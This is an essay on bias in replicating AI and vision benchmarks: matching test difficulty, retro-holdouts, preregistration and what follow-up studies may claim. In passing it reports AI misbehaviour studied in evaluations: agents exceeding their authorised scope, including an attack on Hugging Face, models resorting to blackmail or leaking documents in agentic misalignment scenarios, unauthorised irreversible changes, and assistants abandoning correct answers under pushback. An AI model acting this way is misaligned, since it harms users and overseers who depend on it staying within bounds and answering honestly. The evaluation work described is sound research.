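A team can also use old outputs to make new cases as hard as the old ones, instead of harder. This can go wrong even though the aim is a fair comparison. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains how with two piles of coins. One pile holds rigged coins that always land heads, and the other holds fair coins. Someone who wants fair coins that match the rigged ones flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads each time, about one in 1,024. Those fair coins have the same results as the rigged ones over the ten flips. But if she flips them ten more times, each will land heads about five times.

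A test case's measured difficulty is partly due to chance, so a team that picks new cases because their measured difficulty matches that of the old ones will pick some that match only by chance.

### Why a replication wants equal difficulty

Unless the two evaluations are equally difficult, a higher failure rate on Evaluation B may only mean that its cases are harder. Medical researchers have the same problem when they repeat a drug trial for an age-dependent disease, because the results aren't comparable unless the patients in both trials have similar ages. Engstrom and colleagues use the term "statistic matching" for choosing or reweighting the new data until some measured quantity, such as age or difficulty, has the same distribution as in the old data.

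The best-studied example is a remake of ImageNet, a test in which a classifier assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 categories. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that the original makers had also used. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 images and asked which contained a given object. At least ten workers saw each image, and the grids included some original ImageNet images for comparison. An image's selection frequency is the share of these workers who selected it.

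Recht and colleagues then built three test sets of 10,000 images from the same candidates and removed any wrongly labelled images by hand:

| How they chose the images in each category | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| The ten that workers selected most often | 0.93 | +2.1 points |
| Ten that at least 70% of workers selected | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
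| Ten that matched the original images' selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one source, yet accuracy differs between them by about 14 points. That gap is larger than the range in accuracy across nearly all the neural networks in the study. A replication that ignored difficulty could therefore produce very different results depending on which photographs it used.

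The matched set became known as ImageNet-V2. The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, so the new ones seemed slightly easier for people to recognise, yet every classifier did much worse on them.

### How the matching step went wrong

For each category, Recht and colleagues sorted the original images into bands by selection frequency and drew new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the original goldfish images had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images came from that band.

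But ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select an image. Suppose seven out of ten workers select a photograph from ImageNet, and seven out of ten select one from the new candidates. The matching step treats the two photographs as equivalent, but the ImageNet one is probably clearer, because ImageNet's makers had already discarded unclear images, while the candidates still included many. Chance is more likely to have lowered the ImageNet photograph's score and raised the new one's.

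Engstrom and colleagues work this out in a simple model. They assume that the true selection frequencies of the candidates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution and those of the original images follow Beta(α + 1, β), which is shifted towards clearer images. If n workers see each image, the true frequencies in the matched set follow a mixture:

matched set = n / (n + α + β) × original + (α + β) / (n + α + β) × candidates

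If α and β are both 2, the original images have an average of 0.60 and the candidates have an average of 0.50. With ten workers, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so the matched set's true average is 0.714 × 0.60 + 0.286 × 0.50 = 0.571. The set is as unclear as if the team had taken 29% of it from the candidates without filtering. Its measured average is still 0.60, because matching makes the measured averages equal. With 40 workers, the true average rises to 0.591, but no finite number of workers brings it to 0.60.

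Under the same model, the ImageNet photograph that seven out of ten workers selected has an expected true frequency of 10/15, or 0.667, while the new photograph that seven out of ten selected has 9/14, or 0.643. This gap is too small to notice in any single image, but it is in the same direction throughout the set.

### The second measurement

To test this explanation, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers view every ImageNet-V2 image mixed into the same grids as a sample of the originals. Workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7% of the time, whereas the new images had previously appeared to have a 2-point advantage.

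Both figures are well above the earlier ones, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and accepted only workers with good records. These changes are unlikely to explain the difference between the sets, because the workers couldn't tell which set an image came from. The original data also show the bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five of the workers' judgements per image, the accuracy drop grew from about 12 points to 14. When they removed the least clear candidates before matching, using judgements they didn't use in the matching itself, accuracy on the matched set rose by about 3 points, although its measured selection frequency hardly changed.

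They then estimated how much of the average accuracy drop of 11.7 points would remain if both sets had the same true selection frequencies:

1. They reweighted the ImageNet-V2 images so that their newly measured frequencies matched those of the originals. The drop shrank to 5.7 points. This is another matching step on noisy data, so some bias remained even with 40 workers.
2. They estimated the remaining bias with the jackknife, a method that leaves out one worker at a time and uses the resulting changes to predict what unlimited workers would show. The drop fell to 4.6 points.
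3. In a separate approach, they modelled the true frequencies directly, allowing for chance in who saw each image. This gave a drop of 3.6 points, with a margin of 1.5.

On the third estimate, differences in selection frequency account for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The remaining 3.6 could include other biases, such as a change in workers' standards in the years between the two projects. If the standards did change, the original images passed under the old standard and also did well under the new one, while the new images passed only under the new one.

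### Harder for models but not for people

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) explain the drop differently in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*. They attribute it to the scoring method. Many photographs show several objects, but ImageNet accepts only one label per photograph, so a classifier that answers "desk" is marked wrong if the official label is "laptop". Such images seem to be somewhat more common in ImageNet-V2, and Anzaku and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they took all the valid labels into account. Images with several objects may also have lower selection frequencies, so the two explanations may partly account for the same drop, and their effects can't simply be added together.

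Scoring probably doesn't fully explain why models do worse on ImageNet-V2 than on the original ImageNet. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) accepted any correct label and still found a drop of 5 to 8 percentage points. They also trained five people to do the full task and tested them on 1,000 images from each set. Each person's accuracy differed by less than a point between the two sets.

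This result counts against the claim that the new images are simply harder. They could still be harder, since an unclear photograph may slow a careful person down without making them less accurate. The five people had reference photographs and a long labelling guide, and typically spent 26 seconds on an image, while the online workers scanned a grid of 48. In any case, two sets that are equally hard for people can differ in difficulty for models, so Evaluation B's team can't establish equal difficulty by asking colleagues to rate the cases.

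### A retrospective holdout for TruthfulQA

Matching also matters to researchers who want to know whether models have learned a public benchmark's answers. A gap between public and private scores would suggest this, but most benchmarks have no private cases. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, propose writing a private set afterwards, which they call a retro-holdout. If a model does better on the public set than on an equivalent retro-holdout, exposure to the public cases must explain the difference.

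In one follow-up to part of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, people wrote all the new questions without help from language models, so that no model's habits could influence the cases. They repeatedly drew an original question at random and wrote a new one with a similar topic and structure. Their instructions were to avoid facts that nobody knew when TruthfulQA came out and to include mistakes like those in the original.

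The new set then had to pass four tests. It passed each one if the difference from the original was not significant at the 5% level:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Do models that predate TruthfulQA score equally on both sets? | Differences of −1.3 ± 2.8, −1.2 ± 7.4 and −3.3 ± 8.0 points for three models |
| Are the questions within each set about equally similar in meaning? | No significant difference, with a p-value of 6.7% |
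| Can a language model trained for the purpose tell the sets apart? | Right 53.7% of the time, against 50% by chance |
| Can people pick out the one new question among three? | Right 31.3% of the time, against 33.3% by chance |

Haimes and colleagues tested twenty models on both sets. Some scored as much as 16 percentage points higher on the public questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B.

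The retro-holdout covers only the questions that TruthfulQA's creators had not filtered with GPT-3. To remake the filtered ones, Haimes and colleagues would have had to run new questions through the same version of GPT-3 and discard those it answered correctly, but that version was no longer available. Filtering with another model would have removed different questions, and without any filter the new questions would have been too easy for models related to GPT-3. Once a model is unavailable, a follow-up study can't faithfully repeat a selection made with it or include it in a bridge run.

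### Why passing a test is weak evidence of equality

A test may find no significant difference only because it is too imprecise to detect one. The table in *Benchmark Inflation* doesn't specify whether the 8.0 in −3.3 ± 8.0 is a 95% margin or a standard error. The true difference for that model could plausibly be anywhere from −11 to +5 points if it is a 95% margin, or from about −19 to +12 if it is a standard error. Even the narrower range includes a difference as large as GPT-4's whole gap. The estimate of −1.3 ± 2.8 is more reassuring, but it comes from one old model.

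Old models are also poor measures of difficulty. Haimes and colleagues compare them to a primary school pupil who takes two mathematics tests, one covering every school year and the other combining the lower years with university material. The pupil may get the same score on both because they can't answer anything beyond the lower years. To reduce this problem, Haimes and colleagues gave the old models example questions, a more helpful prompt and more than one guess. These changes help, but they can't show how the two sets compare in difficulty for a model as strong as GPT-4.

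The other three tests measure resemblance, not difficulty. Haimes and colleagues applied some of them to 50 published questions from GSM1k, a remake of the mathematics test GSM8K. A trained model could tell the two apart slightly better than chance, and the comparison of meaning gave a p-value of 3.0%, just below the 5% threshold, while their own result of 6.7% was just above it. GSM1k's questions could still be as hard as GSM8K's. A writer could also make a problem much harder by changing one number, without making it look different.

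The new set was also unlikely to pass at the first attempt. Haimes and colleagues recommend revising the questions until it does, and provide software that shows which features distinguish them from the originals. Revising the wording to resemble the original is reasonable, but a team that also repeats the difficulty test after each revision and stops when the set passes is tuning the cases to that test.

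Suppose a new set has a true failure rate of 30%, the original has 20%, and each contains 100 unrelated cases. An ordinary significance test would miss the difference about 63% of the time, and the new set would pass as a match. If the team tries up to three equally hard versions in independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 95%. A smaller set would pass even more easily, which rewards the team for collecting less evidence. A better rule would require the whole margin of error around the difference in failure rates to fall within a limit that the team set in advance, such as 3 points either way.

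These objections cast more doubt on the size of the gaps than on their existence. In a separate study that Haimes and colleagues cite, researchers hid a wrong answer from the list of options in TruthfulQA questions and asked models to fill it in. GPT-4 reproduced it word for word 12% of the time and Mistral 7B 15% of the time, which suggests that both had seen some of the questions in training. Part of the 16-point gap could still come from a difference in difficulty.

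### One set of measurements to match, another to check

The remedy, like flipping the coins again, is to check the match with judgements that were not used to make it. Engstrom and colleagues tried this on Recht and colleagues' original data, where most candidate images had ten judgements. They used five to match the new images to ImageNet and kept the rest for checking. On the judgements used for matching, the new images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, the same as ImageNet's. On the others, the average was 0.69, which revealed a bias that the matching judgements could not have shown.

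For Evaluation B, the measurements would be an old assistant's failures. Suppose the team writes 1,000 candidate cases with more forceful pushback than A's, and the assistant's probability of failing each case follows a Beta(2,4) distribution, which averages 33.3%. The team wants 400 cases that match A's 20% failure rate. It runs the assistant once on each candidate, then randomly draws 80 cases from the roughly 333 that the assistant failed and 320 from those it passed. The measured failure rate on these 400 cases is exactly 20%, but the assistant will fail about 126 of them, or 31.4%, if the team runs it again.

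More runs help, but slowly. If the team runs the old assistant n times on each of A's cases and each candidate, and matches the number of failures, the expected rate on a fresh run is (0.20n + 2) / (n + 6), provided there are enough candidates to choose from:

| Runs used for matching | Failure rate on those runs | Failure rate on fresh runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 31.4% |
| 5 | 20% | 27.3% |
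| 10 | 20% | 25.0% |
| 50 | 20% | 21.4% |

A new assistant that behaved exactly like the old one would therefore appear less safe, because it would fail 20% of A but 31.4% of a version of B matched on single runs. If the candidates had been milder than A's cases, the new assistant would have appeared safer.

With ten runs per case, the team could match on five and check on the other five. It would find a failure rate of about 27% instead of 20% and know that B was still too hard. It could then write milder candidates, since the bias shrinks as the candidates come closer to A's cases. But if the team uses the second five runs to choose a better set, those runs become matching data too, and the next check needs new ones.

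The team can't tell from fresh runs of the same assistant whether the match holds for other assistants. Suppose a rival company's assistant also fails 20% of A and 33.3% of the candidates, but its weaknesses are unrelated to the old assistant's. The rival will still fail about 33.3% of B, however many runs the team uses for matching. The team should therefore match on several assistants and check the match on others it left out. Even if the match succeeds, the old assistant's 20% failure rate on B can no longer count as a replication of A's result.

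The team would often do better to freeze B without matching on outputs, then measure any difference in difficulty with a bridge run. This doesn't make the sets equally difficult, but it keeps B's cases independent of the old outputs.

A team can avoid almost all of this problem by splitting its original cases at random and holding one part back for the follow-up. Recht and colleagues would have preferred to use images that ImageNet's makers had split off at random from a larger original collection and hidden for several years, but they knew of no such set. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of how well language-model benchmarks measure what they claim to, advises benchmark makers to maintain a held-out set. A random split makes the two parts equally hard on average for every model, including future ones, without anyone having to measure difficulty. With only 20 templates held back,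 though, chance could make one part several points harder than the other.

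## What a follow-up study may claim as confirmation

Most follow-up teams have no held-back cases and have read at least some of the earlier outputs. They can still publish useful results if they claim no more than their method of creating cases supports. The four claims below, ordered from narrowest to broadest, cover most of what the Evaluation B team might want to report.

### Four claims and their wording

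| Claim | A sentence B's authors could defend | A sentence that overstates |
|---|---|---|
| Known failures are fixed | "Of the 80 cases that the old assistant failed in A, the retrained assistant passed 76. The old one passed 15 when we reran it." | "The retrained assistant no longer gives in to pushback." |
| Models fail under cases built to be hard | "We kept the 200 of our 1,000 drafts that the old assistant failed. On a rerun it failed 67 of them." | "Under pressure, the assistant gives in a third of the time." |
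| The finding recurs on fresh cases from the same recipe | "A's transcripts suggested that the assistant gives in more to users who claim expertise. On new cases, it failed 30 of 100 with such users and 12 of 100 with other users." | "An independent study confirms that claims of expertise make AI assistants give in." |
| Untouched confirmation | "Writers who knew only A's 20% figure wrote 200 new cases. The old assistant failed 41 of them (20.5%), which agrees with A within the 10-point margin we registered." | "AI assistants give in to one objection in five." |

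To claim that known failures are fixed, the team needs only to rerun the old cases on both assistants with A's protocol and scorer. But an assistant that passes all 100 attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 3%.

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* includes a claim of this kind. In July 2026, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI then drew on the incident to build a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its intended scope. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that the problem was fixed in scenarios like those in the test, but OpenAI uses it to support the much broader claim that Astra is its most aligned model. Six days after publishing Astra's safety report, OpenAI added that an absence of observed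 failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. It also clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training, which matters because a test that already existed could have influenced the training.

A team can make a claim about hard cases even if the cases aren't independent of earlier outputs, but it has to rerun every model, check the cases by hand, and report how many drafts it wrote. It can then report that the weakness exists and how often the old assistant shows it on these 200 cases. The claim is overstated if it leaves out that the cases were selected, because selection raised the failure rate from 20% to 33.5% in this example.

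To claim that a finding recurs on fresh cases, the team needs a written recipe for making those cases, covering the sources, the templates and the rules for filling them in. The team may have read A's transcripts before writing the recipe. Once the recipe is fixed, they produce new cases without testing drafts on a model or dropping any case because of a model's answer, so the result can differ from what they expected. But a recipe can also copy incidental features of the old cases. If the nurse in A mentions 20 years on the ward, and the recipe gives every expert user a similar line, B may be measuring the effect of seniority instead of expertise. The team should therefore disclose where the idea came from, as Gringras did by stating that pilot results had motivated the scaffolding study.

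A follow-up study may claim independent confirmation only if its cases, protocol and scorer were settled without using the original study's outputs. Reusing the original judge unchanged doesn't guarantee this, because the original team may have adjusted the judge's rubric while reading the replies it scored. In that case, the follow-up may claim only that the finding recurs on new cases.

The 10-point margin in the example is wide because A's figure is imprecise. With standard errors of 4.7 points for A and 2.9 for B, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −8.6 to 9.6 points, so a 5-point margin would have been impossible to meet. Even an untouched result applies only to the assistant the team tested and the kind of pushback its cases represent, so it doesn't support the general claim that "AI assistants give in to one objection in five."

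### Thirteen predictions and one test

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) studies whether language models can predict their own behaviour. In one of its nine evaluations, which resembles Evaluation A, a model answers a question, the user insists on a different option, and the researchers measure how often the model abandons a correct answer in each of 57 academic subjects. They also ask the model to estimate the rate for each subject, and score the estimates by their correlation with the measured rates.

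Across the nine evaluations, the average correlation was 0.04 for models given only a description of the situation. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But when the researchers asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28, so the models' answers seemed to reflect information about AI systems in general rather than about themselves.

To reach these results, Blandfort and Pawar first divided the material for eight of the evaluations into a development pool and a test set. They used the development pool and six smaller models to choose the best prompt and settings for each way of asking. They then wrote down 13 predictions, with numerical limits and replacement wording for each possible failure, before scoring the test set once.

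One prediction was that the self-reports of frontier models would be better than those of smaller models by less than 0.05. The researchers had set this margin at a fifth of the correlation that the best way of asking achieved on the development pool. Under the plan, they could claim equivalence if the whole 95% interval for the difference fell within the margin. If only the upper end fell within it, they could claim that any advantage was smaller than the margin. If the interval included zero but extended above the margin, they could report only that they had found no difference.

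Nine of the 13 predictions held as specified. The other four had these results:

| Prediction | Result on the test set |
|---|---|
| Models' answers fit their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour mainly on two evaluations, PropensityBench (misuse under pressure) and Capability (general knowledge), where the advantages had been 0.21 and 0.17 | Failed: the advantages were −0.11 and 0.03 |
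| When another model writes practice scenarios to predict behaviour, showing it the real test questions helps, as it had by 0.22 | Failed: the difference was −0.01, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.09 |
| Frontier models' self-reports are better by less than 0.05 | Weakened: the difference was 0.02, but the interval ran from −0.12 to 0.17 |
| Behaviour differs least between models on two named evaluations and most on two others | Partly held: the two lowest were right, but PropensityBench came fourth instead of in the top two |

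If the researchers had stopped at the development pool, they could have published the two failed predictions as findings. The prediction about PropensityBench and Capability was especially vulnerable to chance, because they chose those two evaluations after seeing large advantages there and PropensityBench had only 10 test conditions per model. For the comparison between frontier and smaller models, they used the weaker wording they had prepared and reported no detectable improvement.

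The eight evaluations don't meet the strict definition of untouched confirmation, because earlier outputs helped determine the settings. They do show that the findings recur on new material from the same evaluations. Using earlier outputs is also unlikely to have produced the main result, that self-reports were weak. The researchers chose settings that made each method as accurate as possible, which should have helped the self-reports.

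The ninth evaluation comes closer to confirmation on untouched data. It uses Anthropic's agentic misalignment scenarios, in which a model facing a threat to its goals can resort to blackmail, leak documents or let someone die. Blandfort and Pawar tuned nothing on these scenarios. They took the settings from the other evaluations, froze the plan, and then scored the results once. When models saw only a description, self-reports were again weak, with a correlation of 0.19, and questions about AI agents in general did worse (0.10). When models saw the exact scenarios, the general questions did better (0.27) than questions about the model itself (0.18). However, the researchers disclose that they ran early self-report scripts on the same scenarios in a June 2026 pilot. They didn't use those results to select anything, but they still write that the evaluation "is not virgin" and exclude it from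 the tests of the 13 predictions.

The researchers were less careful with one result that they added after seeing the test scores. Models gave more flattering estimates about themselves than about AI agents in general, by 0.15 on average where a high rate is harmful. The body of the paper labels this comparison descriptive, but the abstract calls it a "robust effect" without that label. The effect may well be robust, since it extends a registered prediction that held, but the abstract should include the label too because many readers see only the abstract.

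### A model released after the plan

A team can also wait for a new model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes this for researchers who use language models to label data. These researchers can p-hack by rewording the prompt until the labels support the conclusion they want. Under the proposal, they develop their procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model released after registration.

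They tried this on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, a model judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. AI writing tools weren't widely available then, so the true rate was presumably zero. In the other, it compared 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day should have been lower about half the time. They ran each task in 11 configurations, which varied the prompt, the examples and the sampling settings, and counted a result as a hack if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

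Thomas and colleagues first tested 14 existing models and registered their plan on 25 March 2026. Grok 4.20 came out six days later and became the confirmatory model. Seven configurations had produced a hack on the model released just before registration, GPT 5.4, and six of them failed to do so on Grok 4.20. The group then tested five later models as exploratory follow-ups:

| Model | Hacks on reviews | Hacks on food diaries |
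|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (confirmatory) | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | No valid results |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 |

Across all 20 models, 73.9% of the hacks on reviews and 72.7% of those on food diaries did not carry over to the next model. For each provider separately, at least half did not carry over, though some of these samples were very small.

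All seven hacks in the confirmatory analysis came from GPT 5.4, which wasn't on the registered list of pilot models. The paper discloses this in a footnote but underestimates the problem, calling it irrelevant to the confirmatory analysis. The latest model on the registered list, GPT 5.3 Chat, had five hacks, and none of them worked on Grok 4.20. The conclusion therefore still holds, although five or seven configurations are too few for a precise estimate.

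The published results also suggest why so many hacks failed to carry over. On the food diaries, 24% of all valid results counted as hacks, and a configuration that had hacked one model hacked the next only slightly more often, 27% of the time. Most of these hacks were probably due to chance, since a model that guessed at random on 100 pairs would reach the 53% threshold about 31% of the time. On the reviews, only 12% of all results were hacks, but hacks carried over 26% of the time, so successive models probably shared some real weaknesses. Waiting for a new model removes the effect of chance, but it does not remove weaknesses that the new model shares with the old one.

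This distinction matters if a team tunes its cases on old models and tests them on a model that didn't exist yet. The team can't have fitted the cases to the new model's own random errors, but the cases will still be unusually hard for it if it inherits its predecessors' weaknesses. In the earlier example, a newer assistant from the same developer failed about 31% of the cases that its predecessor had failed, compared with 20% of the unselected pool. The 31% figure would be misleading as a general failure rate even if the team had registered everything a year before the newer assistant's release. A test on a new model is therefore not untouched if outputs from the model's predecessors shaped the cases.

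Thomas and colleagues' results can't show how large this effect is for tuned cases, because they varied the configurations and took the first 100 items from each dataset. Their approach fits Evaluation B best if the team tuned only the system prompt or another setting. If the team tuned the cases, it could defend the claim that "the new assistant fails 31% of a set of cases that we built from its predecessor's failures." To estimate how often the assistant gives in generally, the team would also need untuned cases. Waiting can also cause a problem if the cases are public, because the new model's developer may have trained on them.

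The 20 tasks in Khurdi's *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) give an AI agent access to simulated business software and test whether it makes unauthorised, irreversible changes. In one, the agent should stop because a change lacks the required approval. Khurdi adjusted the difficulty using only two development models, then ran the tasks on three other models that had had no contact with the test software before the registered run. This weakens the objection that the tasks were designed to make those three models fail.

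The plan also limited what the study could claim. Khurdi estimated how often a single run would miss a task on which a model sometimes causes damage. The rate was 80% on the development models and 57.5% on the three held-out models. The held-out figure came from only five combinations of model and task, and the plan required at least eight, so the paper reports it as underpowered and "not as confirmation". The paper also labels its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 exploratory, because the plan excluded frontier models from the confirmatory group.

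### One repaired case

Suppose the team freezes Evaluation B, runs all 400 cases and finds 80 failures. A reader then notices that one prompt contains an incorrect dose. Khurdi used a strict rule for a related problem. A held-out model would lose that status if anyone repaired the test software after the model had run. This makes sense for software that affects every run. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of four preregistered studies of the software around a language model, had an even stricter plan, which downgraded every claim to "descriptive only" if the researchers recorded a deviation. They applied this rule to their fourth study.

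Such a rule would be excessive for a single bad case, and it would give teams a reason not to report small mistakes. The wrong dose can change the result by at most a quarter of a percentage point. The team should publish the original 20.0% and a second figure that excludes the case. If the assistant had failed that case, the second figure would be 79 of 399, or 19.8%. Someone who hasn't seen the scores should then check the other 399 cases for the same fault. If the team repairs the case and runs it again, it should report the new answer as a separate result.

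The conclusion changes if the team finds 30 "bad" cases and all of them are failures. Removing them would lower the failure rate to 50 of 370, or 13.5%. The team could still report the original rate, but it could call the revised rate confirmation untouched by the results only if someone who hadn't seen those results identified the same 30 cases.

A mistake in running the test requires a similar correction. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had misconfigured the earlier run. That day it also added Astra's results on updated versions of some alignment tests in an appendix, with a note in the main report. A dated log records both changes, so readers can tell a corrected score from a score on a changed test.

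### Authors who saw only aggregate scores

An author who knows only A's 20% figure can write cases for an untouched confirmation if she would have used the same recipe had the figure been 5% or 45%. The report should still mention that she knew the figure, because it may have affected broad choices such as the margin.

"Aggregate" can also mean a failure rate for each of A's 40 templates, which is much more revealing. If she saw those rates, she knows that the nurse template had a high failure rate and can write more cases like it. She could then claim at most that the finding recurs on fresh cases, just as if she had read a summary of the transcripts.

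Repeated scores on drafts of the new set are a greater danger. Suppose the old assistant always gives the same reply to the same prompt, and the author receives only its overall failure rate on 400 draft cases, which is 20%. She removes one case and asks for the new rate. If it falls to 19.8%, the assistant had failed that case, and if it rises to 20.05%, the assistant had passed it. After enough requests, she would know the result of every case without reading any replies. A team that wants to rely on its authors' limited knowledge should therefore give them one score from A and none from drafts of B.

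### Cases written by a model that has seen old transcripts

The team might ask a language model to write the new cases so that nobody who knows the old results is involved. If the model's prompt contains A's transcripts, the cases depend on those transcripts as much as if a person had read them. The finding can still recur on these cases if the team keeps the prompt fixed, keeps every usable draft and tests none of them during writing, but the result isn't untouched confirmation. The cases are tuned if the team runs the drafts on an assistant and asks the writing model to improve the ones the assistant passes.

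Showing old material to the model that writes the new cases can also make those cases less effective. Blandfort and Pawar had GPT-5.5 write practice scenarios for each evaluation, then tested how well models' behaviour in those scenarios predicted their behaviour in the real ones. For the agentic misalignment scenarios, the correlation was 0.56 when GPT-5.5 saw only an abstract description and 0.27 when it also saw the original prompts. With the prompts, it copied the format of an email inbox but rarely recreated the situation that made models misbehave. Models behaved well in nearly all its versions of the lethal scenario, although some models often failed the real one.

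GPT-5.5 was given prompts in that experiment, not transcripts of failures, and the gap may be smaller elsewhere. But the result suggests that Evaluation B's cases could look just like A's while putting less pressure on the assistant, so that a lower failure rate would look like an improvement. The team can reduce both problems by giving the writing model a description of the behaviour and a list of topics, without any old outputs. If A's transcripts are public, the writing model may have been trained on them. The team usually can't rule this out, so it should name the model and disclose the possibility.

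### What to publish about earlier outputs

Readers can check which claim a result supports only if the team publishes a record of how it made the test. Suppose Evaluation B combines 300 cases that its writers produced without testing any drafts and 100 that they selected because the old assistant failed them. The record might look like this:

| Question | Entry for Evaluation B |
|---|---|
| Who saw which outputs, and when? | Two authors read all of A's transcripts in March. The three case writers knew only the 20% figure until they finished the 300 untuned cases in April. |
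| Which models did the team run on drafts? | It ran the old assistant once on each of 500 drafts in May. It ran no model on the drafts of the 300 untuned cases. |
| How many cases did the team edit or drop, and why? | It dropped 400 of the 500 because the assistant passed them. It dropped 20 of the 320 other drafts for factual errors, which a reviewer found without seeing any output. |
| When did the team fix the test? | It registered the cases, protocol and scorer on 1 June and started the test on 3 June. |
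| What changed afterwards? | Nothing |
| How did the old assistant do on untuned cases? | It failed 60 of 300 (20%). |
| How did it do on tuned cases? | It failed 33 of 100 on a rerun (33%). |

The last two entries must stay separate. The untuned cases show no rise from A's 20% failure rate, but combining them with the tuned cases gives 93 failures in 400, or 23.3%, which a reader might mistake for a rise. The tuned cases show that many of the failures recur, but they can't be used to estimate how often the assistant gives in generally.

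Some studies already publish parts of such a record. In *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), a study of language models that decide how long to keep computing, the researchers kept 8,517 questions for a sealed test. They disclosed that earlier work had exposed 5,870 other questions, which they did not use to make any choices. They made no claims about ARC and MMLU, two of the benchmarks they had used for development, because neither had any unused questions left.

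A follow-up study should also report results separately for new cases that overlap with old ones. The plan for *What Does a Harness Repair?* included comparing test items that shared certain five-word phrases with development-stage items to test items that didn't. For Evaluation B, people would instead have to judge whether the scenarios overlap.

The record should also cover work that led to no finding. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists its frozen protocols with their dates and outcomes, including one that produced a null result and one marked "not run". Without such a list, a team could register ten small follow-ups and publish only the one that agreed with A. That follow-up would look properly registered, and readers who didn't know about the other nine couldn't see the selection.

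A record of this kind depends partly on the team's honesty, since outsiders cannot be sure that a writer never opened a transcript. Dated logs of every request to a model make some of it checkable, such as whether the team ran the old assistant on drafts in April. Keeping the record and logs from the first day is much easier than reconstructing them later, because people forget why they dropped a case. If nobody recorded why the team included a case or whether anyone ran its drafts on a model, the team should report that case with the tuned ones.
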